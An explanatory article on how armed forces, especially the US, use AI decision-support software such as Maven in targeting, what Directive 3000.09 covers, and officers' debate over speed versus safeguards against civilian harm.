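# Military Officers' Concerns About AI Targeting, Safeguards and Civilian Harm

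## How a strike is decided and where AI enters

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, check that the attack would be lawful, carry it out and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in it, mostly to search drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals for possible targets and rank them for a commander. The United States used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

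Officers, military lawyers and defence officials disagree about which safeguards a force should have before it relies on AI targeting software, so that it does not kill civilians by mistake. Some think existing law and an accountable commander are enough, and that faster targeting saves lives. Others want tests, trained reviewers and written limits first. In this debate, "AI" refers to several jobs that go wrong in different ways, so this section starts with a single strike.

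### One target, step by step

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a two-storey building at the edge of a town, with aerials on the roof and army trucks outside. An intelligence database already lists the building as an enemy command post. Western forces would broadly follow the steps below to decide whether to strike it, though the names of the steps differ and staff often work on several at once.

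Drone crews and intelligence analysts handle detection. Someone has to watch the video, notice the aerials and connect them with the database entry. Lyngaas reports that retired General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, says gathering and analysing data somewhat limited the pace of American operations in Afghanistan around 2010. AI can now do much of the watching. It can mark vehicles and aerials in hours of video and match them with earlier records. But the record may be out of date. The enemy staff may have left two years ago, the aerials may now belong to a telephone company, and the trucks may belong to the depot next door. When software matches new video with an outdated entry, it makes the entry look confirmed.

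Analysts then have to establish what the building is today. They look for a second source, such as radio traffic or a pattern of visitors. The usual failure is mistaken identity, where they have the right kind of building at the wrong address, or the right address after the occupants have changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the common procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. It did not publish the text, but reporters read it for Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the new doctrine, staff may use AI to corroborate data by comparing what several platforms have collected. Several targeting experts also told Bloomberg News that they hoped for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag an anomaly for a person to look at. Such a check might well save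 the building in the invented example, if the telephone company has a listing. But corroboration is only useful to the extent that the sources are independent, and three databases that all copied one informant's report provide no more evidence than the report itself.

Next comes legal review. In US commands a judge advocate, a military lawyer who works inside the headquarters, advises the commander on whether the strike would be lawful. Three duties in the law of war matter most:

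- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at military targets. A house becomes one when the enemy runs a brigade from it, and normally stops being one when the brigade leaves.
- Proportionality: a commander may not attack a military target if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive beside the military advantage to be expected.
- Precautions: those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians. They have to verify the target, choose a weapon and an hour that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

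These duties fall on people, whatever equipment they use. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the commander remains responsible for verifying the target and weighing the harm, and cannot pass either duty to a machine. Lawyers judge the commander on what was reasonable at the time. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

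The lawyer also checks the rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when, against whom and with whose approval its forces may use force. These can be stricter than the law. Staff compare the target's coordinates with the no-strike list, a register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless the status of the place changes. Computers can make this comparison instantly, and did so long before it was called AI. But if a clinic opened on the ground floor of the target building last spring and nobody registered it, the comparison will find no match, and the lawyer will give advice that is legally sound but based on an outdated record of the building.

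The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian harm a strike may cause. Trained staff base it on the weapon's blast, the building's construction, the distance to the neighbours and the number of civilians likely to be there at that hour. The typical error is to miss civilians nobody saw. A family that shelters in the cellar by day never crosses the camera's view, so an estimate of zero may mean only that no sensor recorded anyone. Software can calculate the blast and count people in long stretches of video, but it would also miss that family. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that engineers can build safeguards for collateral damage estimation and proportionality into these systems at all. Their doubt seems right for proportionality, where someone has to decide how many deaths would be acceptable to destroy a command post, but too strong for the estimate, much of which is arithmetic.

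The file now goes to a commander authorised to approve the strike under the rules of engagement. The commander can approve a target without a human review, in which a person checks the proposed target against the evidence. A commander may also have good reasons to refuse a lawful strike. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether the force could strike within international law and a policy adviser answer whether it should. The essay gives the example of a senior enemy commander in a compound in a crowded district, who has been positively identified and for whom the damage estimate is acceptable. No calculation can settle whether to strike, because he is also in touch with a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire, the compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and he is about to move to an unknown place.

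Such judgements are harder to make when time is short. The same essay uses the widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran to calculate that each decision took about 86 seconds. This assumes that one person decided every strike in turn. Several teams working in parallel, or a list that staff prepared weeks earlier, would allow much more time for each target. Even so, a process developed for a handful of strikes a day would have to change to handle a thousand.

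An aircrew, a drone crew or a gun battery carries out the strike. The facts may change between approval and impact, for example if a bus stops near the target. The duty to take precautions still applies, so the crew must stop the strike if it can see the change and still has time. Guidance software may steer the weapon during its last seconds of flight.

After a strike, analysts assess the damage by comparing before-and-after images to establish whether the strike destroyed the target and whether it hurt civilians. AI can compare images quickly, but overhead cameras can't show bodies under a collapsed roof. If nobody finds the mistake, the old entry that caused it may stay in the database for the next user. When people make the error, investigators can question them. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A War on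 the Rocks article warns that investigators cannot learn in this way from an AI system if nobody can trace how it proposes targets.

### How Maven moves a detection into the queue

US forces now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, software from the American data company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. As Lyngaas describes the video, the software identifies a possible military target and the user can then move that detection into a "workflow", in effect a queue of items for military leaders to consider. Stanley said staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand.

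In the example of the invented building, the aerials and trucks would first appear as a detection. Once someone moved the detection into the workflow, it would become a candidate for a strike, and the people who have to check it and decide on it could work from one record. Maven can change the outcome without firing anything, because it affects how many candidates reach the commander, in what order, and with what evidence. During the war with Iran, the system also ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets.

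No longer copying coordinates by hand between nine programs saves time and reduces the risk of mistyped digits. But each transfer put the item in front of a person who might have noticed something odd. A ranked queue also determines which items a busy commander never reaches. War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for software narrowing the options before human judgement begins.

Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven began as Project Maven, a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it began using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep". A lawyer's approval of a program for sorting video does not cover using it to propose whom to attack, and they argue that such a change of use should trigger a new legal review.

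### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision-support system, which means it analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. People often confuse the two in public debate, perhaps because "killer robots" are the more familiar worry.

Two possible attacks on the invented building show the difference. In the first, Maven proposes the building, a commander approves it and a pilot bombs it. The unseen family's safety depends on whether the staff question the file. In the second, a crew launches a drone over the town, set to find and destroy command posts, and it selects the building because of its aerials. The family's safety then depends on how the designers designed the drone to recognise a command post, and on where and when the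 crew chose to launch it.

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Automated air defences, for example, can shoot down incoming missiles without human intervention, but only under narrow conditions that people set in advance. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a person picks its target, even though nobody steers it after launch.

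The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by whether an operator selects the targets. The operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. A missile that a crew fires at a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one fired into a valley to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even if the two missiles are nearly identical inside.

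The boundary is also becoming less clear on the decision-support side. The April 2026 doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, but its chapter on the future of targeting anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But if software starts the process and a person only watches for reasons to stop it, the term "decision support" would barely describe the software's role.

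### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It was replaced on 25 January 2023 by a version which applies to the design, purchase, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

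The central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", but it sets specific requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must test weapons realistically before fielding them. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

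The directive also requires a senior review for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. The system needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain defensive systems supervised by an operator, such as those that protect a base from a salvo of missiles.

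None of this requires a person to approve each strike. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further operator input, and it sets out how to get approval for them. The official's statement is consistent with this only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop. That reading is defensible, since the person who activates a weapon chooses the place, the time and the kind of target, but it gives a much weaker assurance than most listeners would assume.

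Other governments have chosen different wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British defence doctrine as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia did not join them. It is unclear whether a stricter phrase would lead to stricter practice, because "meaningful" is nearly as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

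### Why software that only recommends may fall outside

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense refers readers to a separate dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The exclusion matters because it may cover Maven, which has no warhead and runs on computers in a headquarters, while a pilot or gun crew fires a separate weapon.

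The directive could also be read to cover Maven. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes autonomy that cues potential targets to operators and prioritises the ones they have selected, which describes part of what Maven does. But the definition is limited to weapon systems that use autonomy for those jobs. The directive plainly covers a target-recognition program aboard an armed drone, though it may not apply if the same program runs on a server and sends its output to the drone's crew as a recommendation.

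If the directive does not apply to the software that helps choose the target, neither do its weapon-specific rules on controls, certified operator training and testing. If it does apply, the software would most likely count as semi-autonomous, so it would still not require the senior review, which is the Pentagon's most demanding check.

The law of war and the rules of engagement still bind a commander who uses Maven, and the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for testing, across all its AI capabilities. A system may also be excluded from the directive because another policy covers it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, gave that reason for leaving out cyber systems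 when the 2023 version was released. For decision support, though, the ethical principles are far more general than the directive's duties they would replace.

Assaad and Dorsey would close the gap through law. They treat decision-support systems as AI-enabled weapon systems and point to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new "means or methods" of warfare as well as new weapons. The United States has not ratified that protocol, but Assaad and Dorsey say the duty arguably binds it anyway as customary law. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, addresses the gap through definitions. The Pentagon would have to change what "weapon system" covers to treat the software kill chain as one in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also thinks the definitions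 need updating, but not replacing.

### The revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The president also asked for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset them if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force.

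The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have been announced by early October, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. The 2023 text is the latest version known to be public.

In the memorandum, the White House also ordered a policy, on the same 90-day deadline, for governing the use of AI in national security systems generally. That policy may matter more for Maven, because it could cover software that recommends targets, whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

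## The case for faster targeting under existing law

Several retired commanders and senior Pentagon officials want AI targeting to go ahead under existing rules. They argue that a commander who approves a strike on the wrong building is equally accountable whether software or a sergeant proposed it. They also expect staffs to make fewer mistakes if AI helps them read more of their own intelligence, and they warn that an enemy will not wait for the United States to perfect its safeguards.

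### The law binds people, whatever the tool

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, told a forum in December 2023 that governments enforce laws against people, not machines, and dismissed the idea of a rogue robot that shoots everything in sight (Defense One, 2023). At a Senate hearing, a defence official named Marks similarly told Senator Mark Kelly that any system the department buys, and any commander who deploys it, must comply with the law of armed conflict, according to a transcript from Kelly's office.

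Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that the law should be the only limit on how the Pentagon uses AI. In January 2026 he told SpaceX employees that he wanted systems without "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek. His dispute with Anthropic stems from the same position.

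When senators pressed Hegseth on human control on 30 April, he told Senator Mike Rounds that there was a human in the loop on decisions (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Senator Jacky Rosen then asked whether there always would be. "We follow the law, and humans make decisions," he said. She kept asking, and the chairman, Roger Wicker, suggested that he answer yes. Hegseth replied that the answer was "we follow the law, absolutely". Moments later he added that AI was not making lethal decisions.

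His last remark describes current practice and doesn't promise that a person will approve every future strike. Following the law or Directive 3000.09 wouldn't guarantee that either. Hegseth may have had a good reason to avoid the word "always", because an air defence system that had to wait for human approval would often fire too late. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gregory Allen, who helped design the current policy, told ABC News that its extra scrutiny of autonomous weapons protects well against misuse. However, much of that scrutiny comes from the directive that President Trump has ordered Hegseth to update.

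Kelly was not satisfied with Marks's answer. He doubted that the law of armed conflict had dealt with machines that choose targets, and wanted Congress to write a framework. He is partly right. The existing duties already cover a commander who uses software, but it is hard to say how far a commander may reasonably rely on a system if nobody has told him its error rate.

Commanders also have their own reasons to be careful. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the Associated Press that the public often underestimates the military's caution with new technology. Commanders want their missions to succeed, she said, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets. This is probably true, but commanders have a stronger incentive to avoid shelling their own side, which they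 will find out about, than to avoid civilian deaths they may never learn of.

### Intelligence that nobody has time to read

In *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026), retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says that his forces collected a huge amount of information about terrorist groups but left a lot of it "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. He favours using AI to help select targets because it can get through the data much faster than people can.

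CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, says that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

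The case for faster targeting is about protecting civilians as much as winning. In the invented example of the building at the edge of town, there may be footage of the enemy staff driving away two years ago, or of a family going down to the cellar each morning. That footage can't help protect civilians if nobody watches it. Anyone who would hold AI back until it is proven has to count the mistakes that overloaded analysts will make in the meantime.

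Cukor's figures also suggest that a force could safely save time by having software do most of the gathering. Analysts could then think longer about each target, and the whole process would still be faster. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, and points out that people can check the software's labels in the same interface, but it gives no comparison of errors before and after. Commanders can use the saved time for checking or for more targets, and at least some of it seems to have gone to more targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that large language models had raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was eroding.

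Shortening a kill chain is good when it removes the copying of coordinates from one program to another, but not when it removes the phone call to a second source. Brigadier General John Cogbill of US Central Command, quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, therefore overstates the case when he says that "shortening kill chains is universally good."

Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, argues that delay kills people too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* he recalls that early in the war in Afghanistan, the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. The United States once passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result. In 2015, planners told him that getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days, because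 for some targets the rules required certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

By Deptula's own account, though, policy caused these delays, not a lack of intelligence or technology. Software would have shortened them only if better information about civilians had persuaded senior commanders to loosen the rules. That could happen, and it may be the best reason for someone who cares mainly about speed to invest in finding civilians.

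Deptula does set a limit. He told Schogol that AI may support the kill chain but should not control it, and that the test is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. This is the directive's standard, and his version is just as vague. His test would seem to be met if a person approved every strike, even if the staff never had time to look at most of the candidates that Maven ranked.

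### The 18th Airborne Corps: 20 people against 2,000

The best-known evidence for the gains from AI comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out those they could not lawfully strike, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with basic simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets, while the developers revised the software in 90-day cycles.

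Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in that cell.

The true ratio may well be smaller than a hundred to one, but the saving in staff would be impressive even if it were much smaller. The Iraq team worked inside a large air operations centre, so if the 2,000 includes other people there, the comparison overstates the saving. The figure of 20 also leaves out the workforce behind the program. At least 21 companies contributed to Maven, and some placed engineers beside the soldiers during exercises.

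It is less clear what the corps matched. General Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency, which Probasco doesn't define further. The comparison seems to be about how much work a cell can do with a given number of people. She gives no accuracy figure, and her purpose was to explain how the army got the software built, not to evaluate it.

A targeting cell's output does not measure its accuracy. A cell that sends 800 targets to the guns has the same output whether 8 of them are wrong or 80. In tests, analysts working with the corps identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Those figures are weak evidence of how accurate the two are together, which is how the corps uses them, and the software has improved since the exercises. But they show that a cell could match a record for efficiency with software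 that was worse than its own analysts at recognising objects.

The Iraq cell also worked to protect civilians, which a count of targets doesn't measure. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the time-sensitive targeting team estimated the risk to civilians before each strike and then looked for ways to reduce it, such as using a different weapon. No civilians live near the practice targets on an army range, so hitting those targets can't show whether a cell of 20 would protect civilians as well as the Iraq cell did. Army leaders now hope to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In the whole 2003 air campaign, coalition aircraft hit 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other mobile, high-priority ones, a total of 842 (Air Force Magazine, 2003).

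In the study, soldiers noticed when changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This counts in the corps's favour because it shows that experienced users can catch some of the software's failures, at least in an exercise, where the organisers know what each target really is.

Although the comparison comes from exercises, in 2026 CSIS still called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, and Toner's account of the military's progress also relies on it. A later CSET study argues that decision-support software could bring similar gains to ammunition resupply and to the 72-hour cycle in which the Air Force plans its daily sorties, without loss of quality or human judgement, though it also warns of new risks. These gains are projections, and the original case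 is still the main evidence for them.

### What adversaries are building

For some officers, the strongest reason to hurry is competition from adversaries. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, while the United States does not. As an example of what they are developing, he described a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement.

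Public evidence supports part of this. Allen told ABC News that Russia has already used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that Chinese manufacturers are developing similar ones. He said nothing in that interview about North Korea or Iran, and Coffman offered no evidence for either. At the April hearing, a senator asked General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how China's military uses AI. Caine said that China was trying to integrate AI across command, intelligence and weapons, as was the United States, and that in many cases the Americans were ahead. His answer did not describe a Chinese decision to do without human control.

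Coffman's contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. US policy, too, permits autonomous weapons after review, and a device that senses movement and fires is similar to a land mine. In the same article, retired Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak says the US military has long used land mines, which can't tell friend from foe and are hard to recall.

If Coffman is right about the adversaries, speed matters most in defence. The crew of a ship under attack from a swarm of drones doesn't have time to discuss each one. The argument for speed is weaker for a planned strike on a building that will still be there the next day. Allen thinks Russia adopts AI faster because it cares much less about killing civilians and its own troops. An American commander has to prepare for such an enemy, but has no obvious reason to accept the same error rate.

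### Using AI to find civilians

Software that searches for tanks could also search for people who should not be hit. Palantir engineers showed how at a 2025 AI exhibition in Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The company's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always consults the no-strike list, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding newer sources, such as mobile phone locations or recent photos from social media and aid organisations. A second program, Target Workbench, uses AI to look for civilians who are only passing through. A targeting officer accepts or rejects each detection, and the accepted ones can go into the next check.

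In the invented example, this could find the unregistered clinic on the ground floor from a local news item or a photo of its sign. It might also reveal the family in the cellar if their phones were on and the network was working. Neither is likely in a bombed town, so a map showing no phones would not mean that the building was empty. The commander's staff also choose the settings, so a hurried unit can use a small radius, little data and few checks. A demonstration at an exhibition shows what a product is meant to do, but not how many civilians it would miss.

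Lauren Spink, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit organisation, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm. She suggests using it to predict how a weapon would damage essential infrastructure, and to account better for local building materials and terrain when estimating damage. A blast model designed for concrete buildings will give badly wrong estimates for mud-brick ones. But she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to understand who lives around a target.

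Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell describes a case from 2010, before any of these AI tools existed. He was flying an F-16 over an Afghan town when gunmen in its buildings attacked an American convoy. The law and the rules of engagement would have allowed him to bomb the buildings. He and his wingman held back because they feared for the civilians nearby and the enemy fire was not doing much damage. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the gunmen. With better data, Cantwell might have known who was in the buildings, but he also had to believe that the risk of waiting was acceptable.

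Deptula says he embraces the new tools meant to make faster targeting safer for civilians, but he would not use them in a war with China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day there, and thinks the important ones, such as a missile commander in a deep bunker, would have no civilians around them. A defence official who spoke anonymously to the magazine disagreed, because Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas. Deptula's exception is awkward for the wider case for faster targeting, because a war with China is the main reason officers give for needing this speed.

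Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested whether AI labels help soldiers tell civilians from combatants, as optimists expect. Each of 81 Australian officer cadets watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops, carrying a rifle or a camera, for example, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' choices. The result may not apply at headquarters, because the cadets could see the stranger for themselves, while a commander who gets a list of coordinates usually can't see the target.

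### Where the investment has gone

In Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence calls for much more of this work, including no-strike lists that update themselves, faster assessments of civilian harm after a strike, and models of how damage spreads, for instance from a power station to the hospitals that depend on it. The former member argues that all of this is possible with current technology, but that the Pentagon has not made it a priority. The department put more than $13 billion into AI in the 2026 budget year, but the former member found no money, programme or research effort in it dedicated to protecting civilians or complying with the law of war.

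That is hard to verify from outside, and the lack of a dedicated budget line doesn't rule out spending. The Air Force already uses Target Workbench, for example, and presumably pays for it out of general funds. At the April hearing Hegseth said that every resource needed to minimise civilian casualties was available. He named legal and intelligence support but did not mention AI built for the purpose. When the Associated Press asked about AI in the military, a Pentagon official talked about tools that help troops identify and strike targets more quickly.

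The essay also points to a shortage of data about civilians. Armed forces have spent heavily on locating the enemy but know comparatively little about where civilians live, where they flee to, and which water plants and power lines they depend on. More software would not fix this quickly, because someone first has to collect the records it would search.

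## The case for conditions before use, and how many officers share it

Officers who want conditions on military AI agree with those who want speed that the law holds people, not software, responsible for a strike. But they conclude that a commander who must answer for a strike needs good reason to trust a system before it helps choose the target. Hardly any of them want armed forces to give up AI. Most of those who have spoken publicly are American, and many have retired, so their statements can't show how many of their colleagues agree. Surveys of officers and cadets in several countries give a partial answer.

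### What Admiral Bradley asked for

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, made the most widely reported recent statement on 19 May 2026 at SOF Week, an annual special forces conference in Tampa, Florida. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) reports that a moderator asked him about using AI to find targets for his troops, which the moderator called a "holy grail". Bradley replied that whoever threw the first stone from a sling had to be confident that it would hit his intended target.

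Konstantin Toropin of the Associated Press, in a report that SecurityWeek republished, presents the speech as caution from the top of the armed forces while Hegseth pushes for rapid AI adoption. In the report, Bradley says he can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

In Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), Bradley called for a "reality check" because very few, if any, of the systems on today's battlefields use "true AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on the weapon or device itself rather than on a distant server. He had no doubt that such systems were possible, but said the person who decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will respect distinction, proportionality and humanity, as the law of armed conflict requires. He added that nobody can hold a machine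 accountable.

The sling is a good image for a weapon that misses, but a poor one for mistaken identity. In the invented example of the building at the edge of town, the bomb lands exactly where the crew intended, but the building is now a telephone company's office. Bradley's reference to distinction does cover this case, but confidence that a weapon will hit its aim point and confidence that the target is correctly identified need different evidence. Engineers can measure on a range how close a weapon lands to its aim point. To trust software that proposes buildings as targets, a commander would need to know how old its records are and how often it is wrong in towns like this one.

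Bradley's own safeguards are mostly familiar. He told the conference that his command tests its AI tools before deployment to make sure they meet its requirements, and that it would keep its current trials and standards for new technology. He also wants special operators who understand the software they use, whom he called "Geeks with Guns". He warned them to stay humble because no algorithm perfectly models a "black swan", a rare event that nobody expected.

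Bradley also promised that there would "always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence". Hegseth would not go that far when Senator Rosen pressed him. Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) describes how military and civilian defence officials have made the same promise at panel after panel, although a human in the loop has never been department policy. Bradley can impose the rule on his own command, but a successor could drop it without any change to Directive 3000.09.

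The promise of a human in the loop may also protect civilians less than it seems to. White and Schogol recount a Los Angeles Times report about a 62-year-old man in Lebanon who had once fought for Hezbollah but by then had an administrative role, rebuilding a village. Israeli AI-powered targeting systems tracked him, and human operators oversaw the drone strike that killed him outside his family home. Whether he was still a lawful target depended on what he now did for Hezbollah, and an operator can't determine that just by confirming a target's identity.

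Bradley's remarks don't suggest that his command is reluctant to use AI. In 2020 a special operations task force in Afghanistan was using Raven Sentry, a system that tried to predict insurgent attacks from satellite images, news reports and social media. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May 2026 that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so that staff could share it more easily with drone operators. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official in Bradley's command, said at the Tampa conference that the command was using AI more and more, "but it's not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it".

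### Data, validation and speed

Dean Korsak, the retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who compared autonomous weapons to land mines, has seen safeguards fail. He pressed his chain of command to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria in 2019. In June 2026 he told Schogol that "data quality, robust validation processes, and appropriate human oversight are all essential".

Each of these conditions would catch a different mistake in the invented example. With better data, the database entry for the command post would carry a date, and someone would have to renew or delete it. If engineers had validated the software, the staff would know how often it mistakes a telephone company's aerials for an army's. With human oversight, somebody would ask when anyone last saw an enemy officer there. None of these conditions makes up for the lack of another. Even a careful reviewer or a well-tested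 program will probably approve the strike if the old entry is the only information available.

Gary Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, is more critical of current policy. He told Lyngaas that the question is how fast one chooses to run with scissors, and that the present approach is to "sprint as fast as we can". He sees this as the core of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. His biggest concerns are predictability and control, meaning that a force must have a certain level of confidence that a system will stay within the law of targeting.

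Corn was talking about autonomous systems, such as drones that can operate without human involvement, but his point about data also applies to decision support. He said that AI, like people, is only as good as the data it can draw on. That supports Korsak's demand for better records, but it is also an argument for keeping the software, because without it the staff would have the same bad records and less time to read them.

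Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, worries about the speed of combat decisions. Soldiers often describe these decisions as an "OODA loop", in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side gains an advantage. Simpson told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs have to get through these loops. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration quoted by Schogol that US forces used AI in the war with Iran to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

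Simpson proposes more legal expertise at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it, and different training for the professions behind the weapons. This would be expensive, and it is in tension with the claim that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000. Lyngaas notes in his account of General Kurilla's remarks that with more data, more people were needed to review and approve the resulting targets. If a force cuts analysts without adding reviewers, the bottleneck moves to review, the one stage where a person might still notice a mistake.

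The two camps are closer than the public argument suggests. Votel and Deptula want people to keep making the decisions, and Bradley and Korsak want their forces to use AI. They mainly disagree about when there has to be evidence of how well a system works. Corn expects investigators of a mistaken strike to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the system. Someone could ask that before the system is used in war. If tests show that the software misidentifies one command post in ten in built-up areas, a commander can require a second source there. If nobody has measured the error rate, an investigator will struggle to say what a reasonable commander should have done.

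Delay also harms people, as Votel's account of unread intelligence shows. But a force can set different conditions for different jobs. A mistake by one of Conley's bots may expose a secret, while software that wrongly proposes a building as a target may get the family in its cellar killed. It would make sense to adopt the bots quickly and be much stricter about the targeting software.

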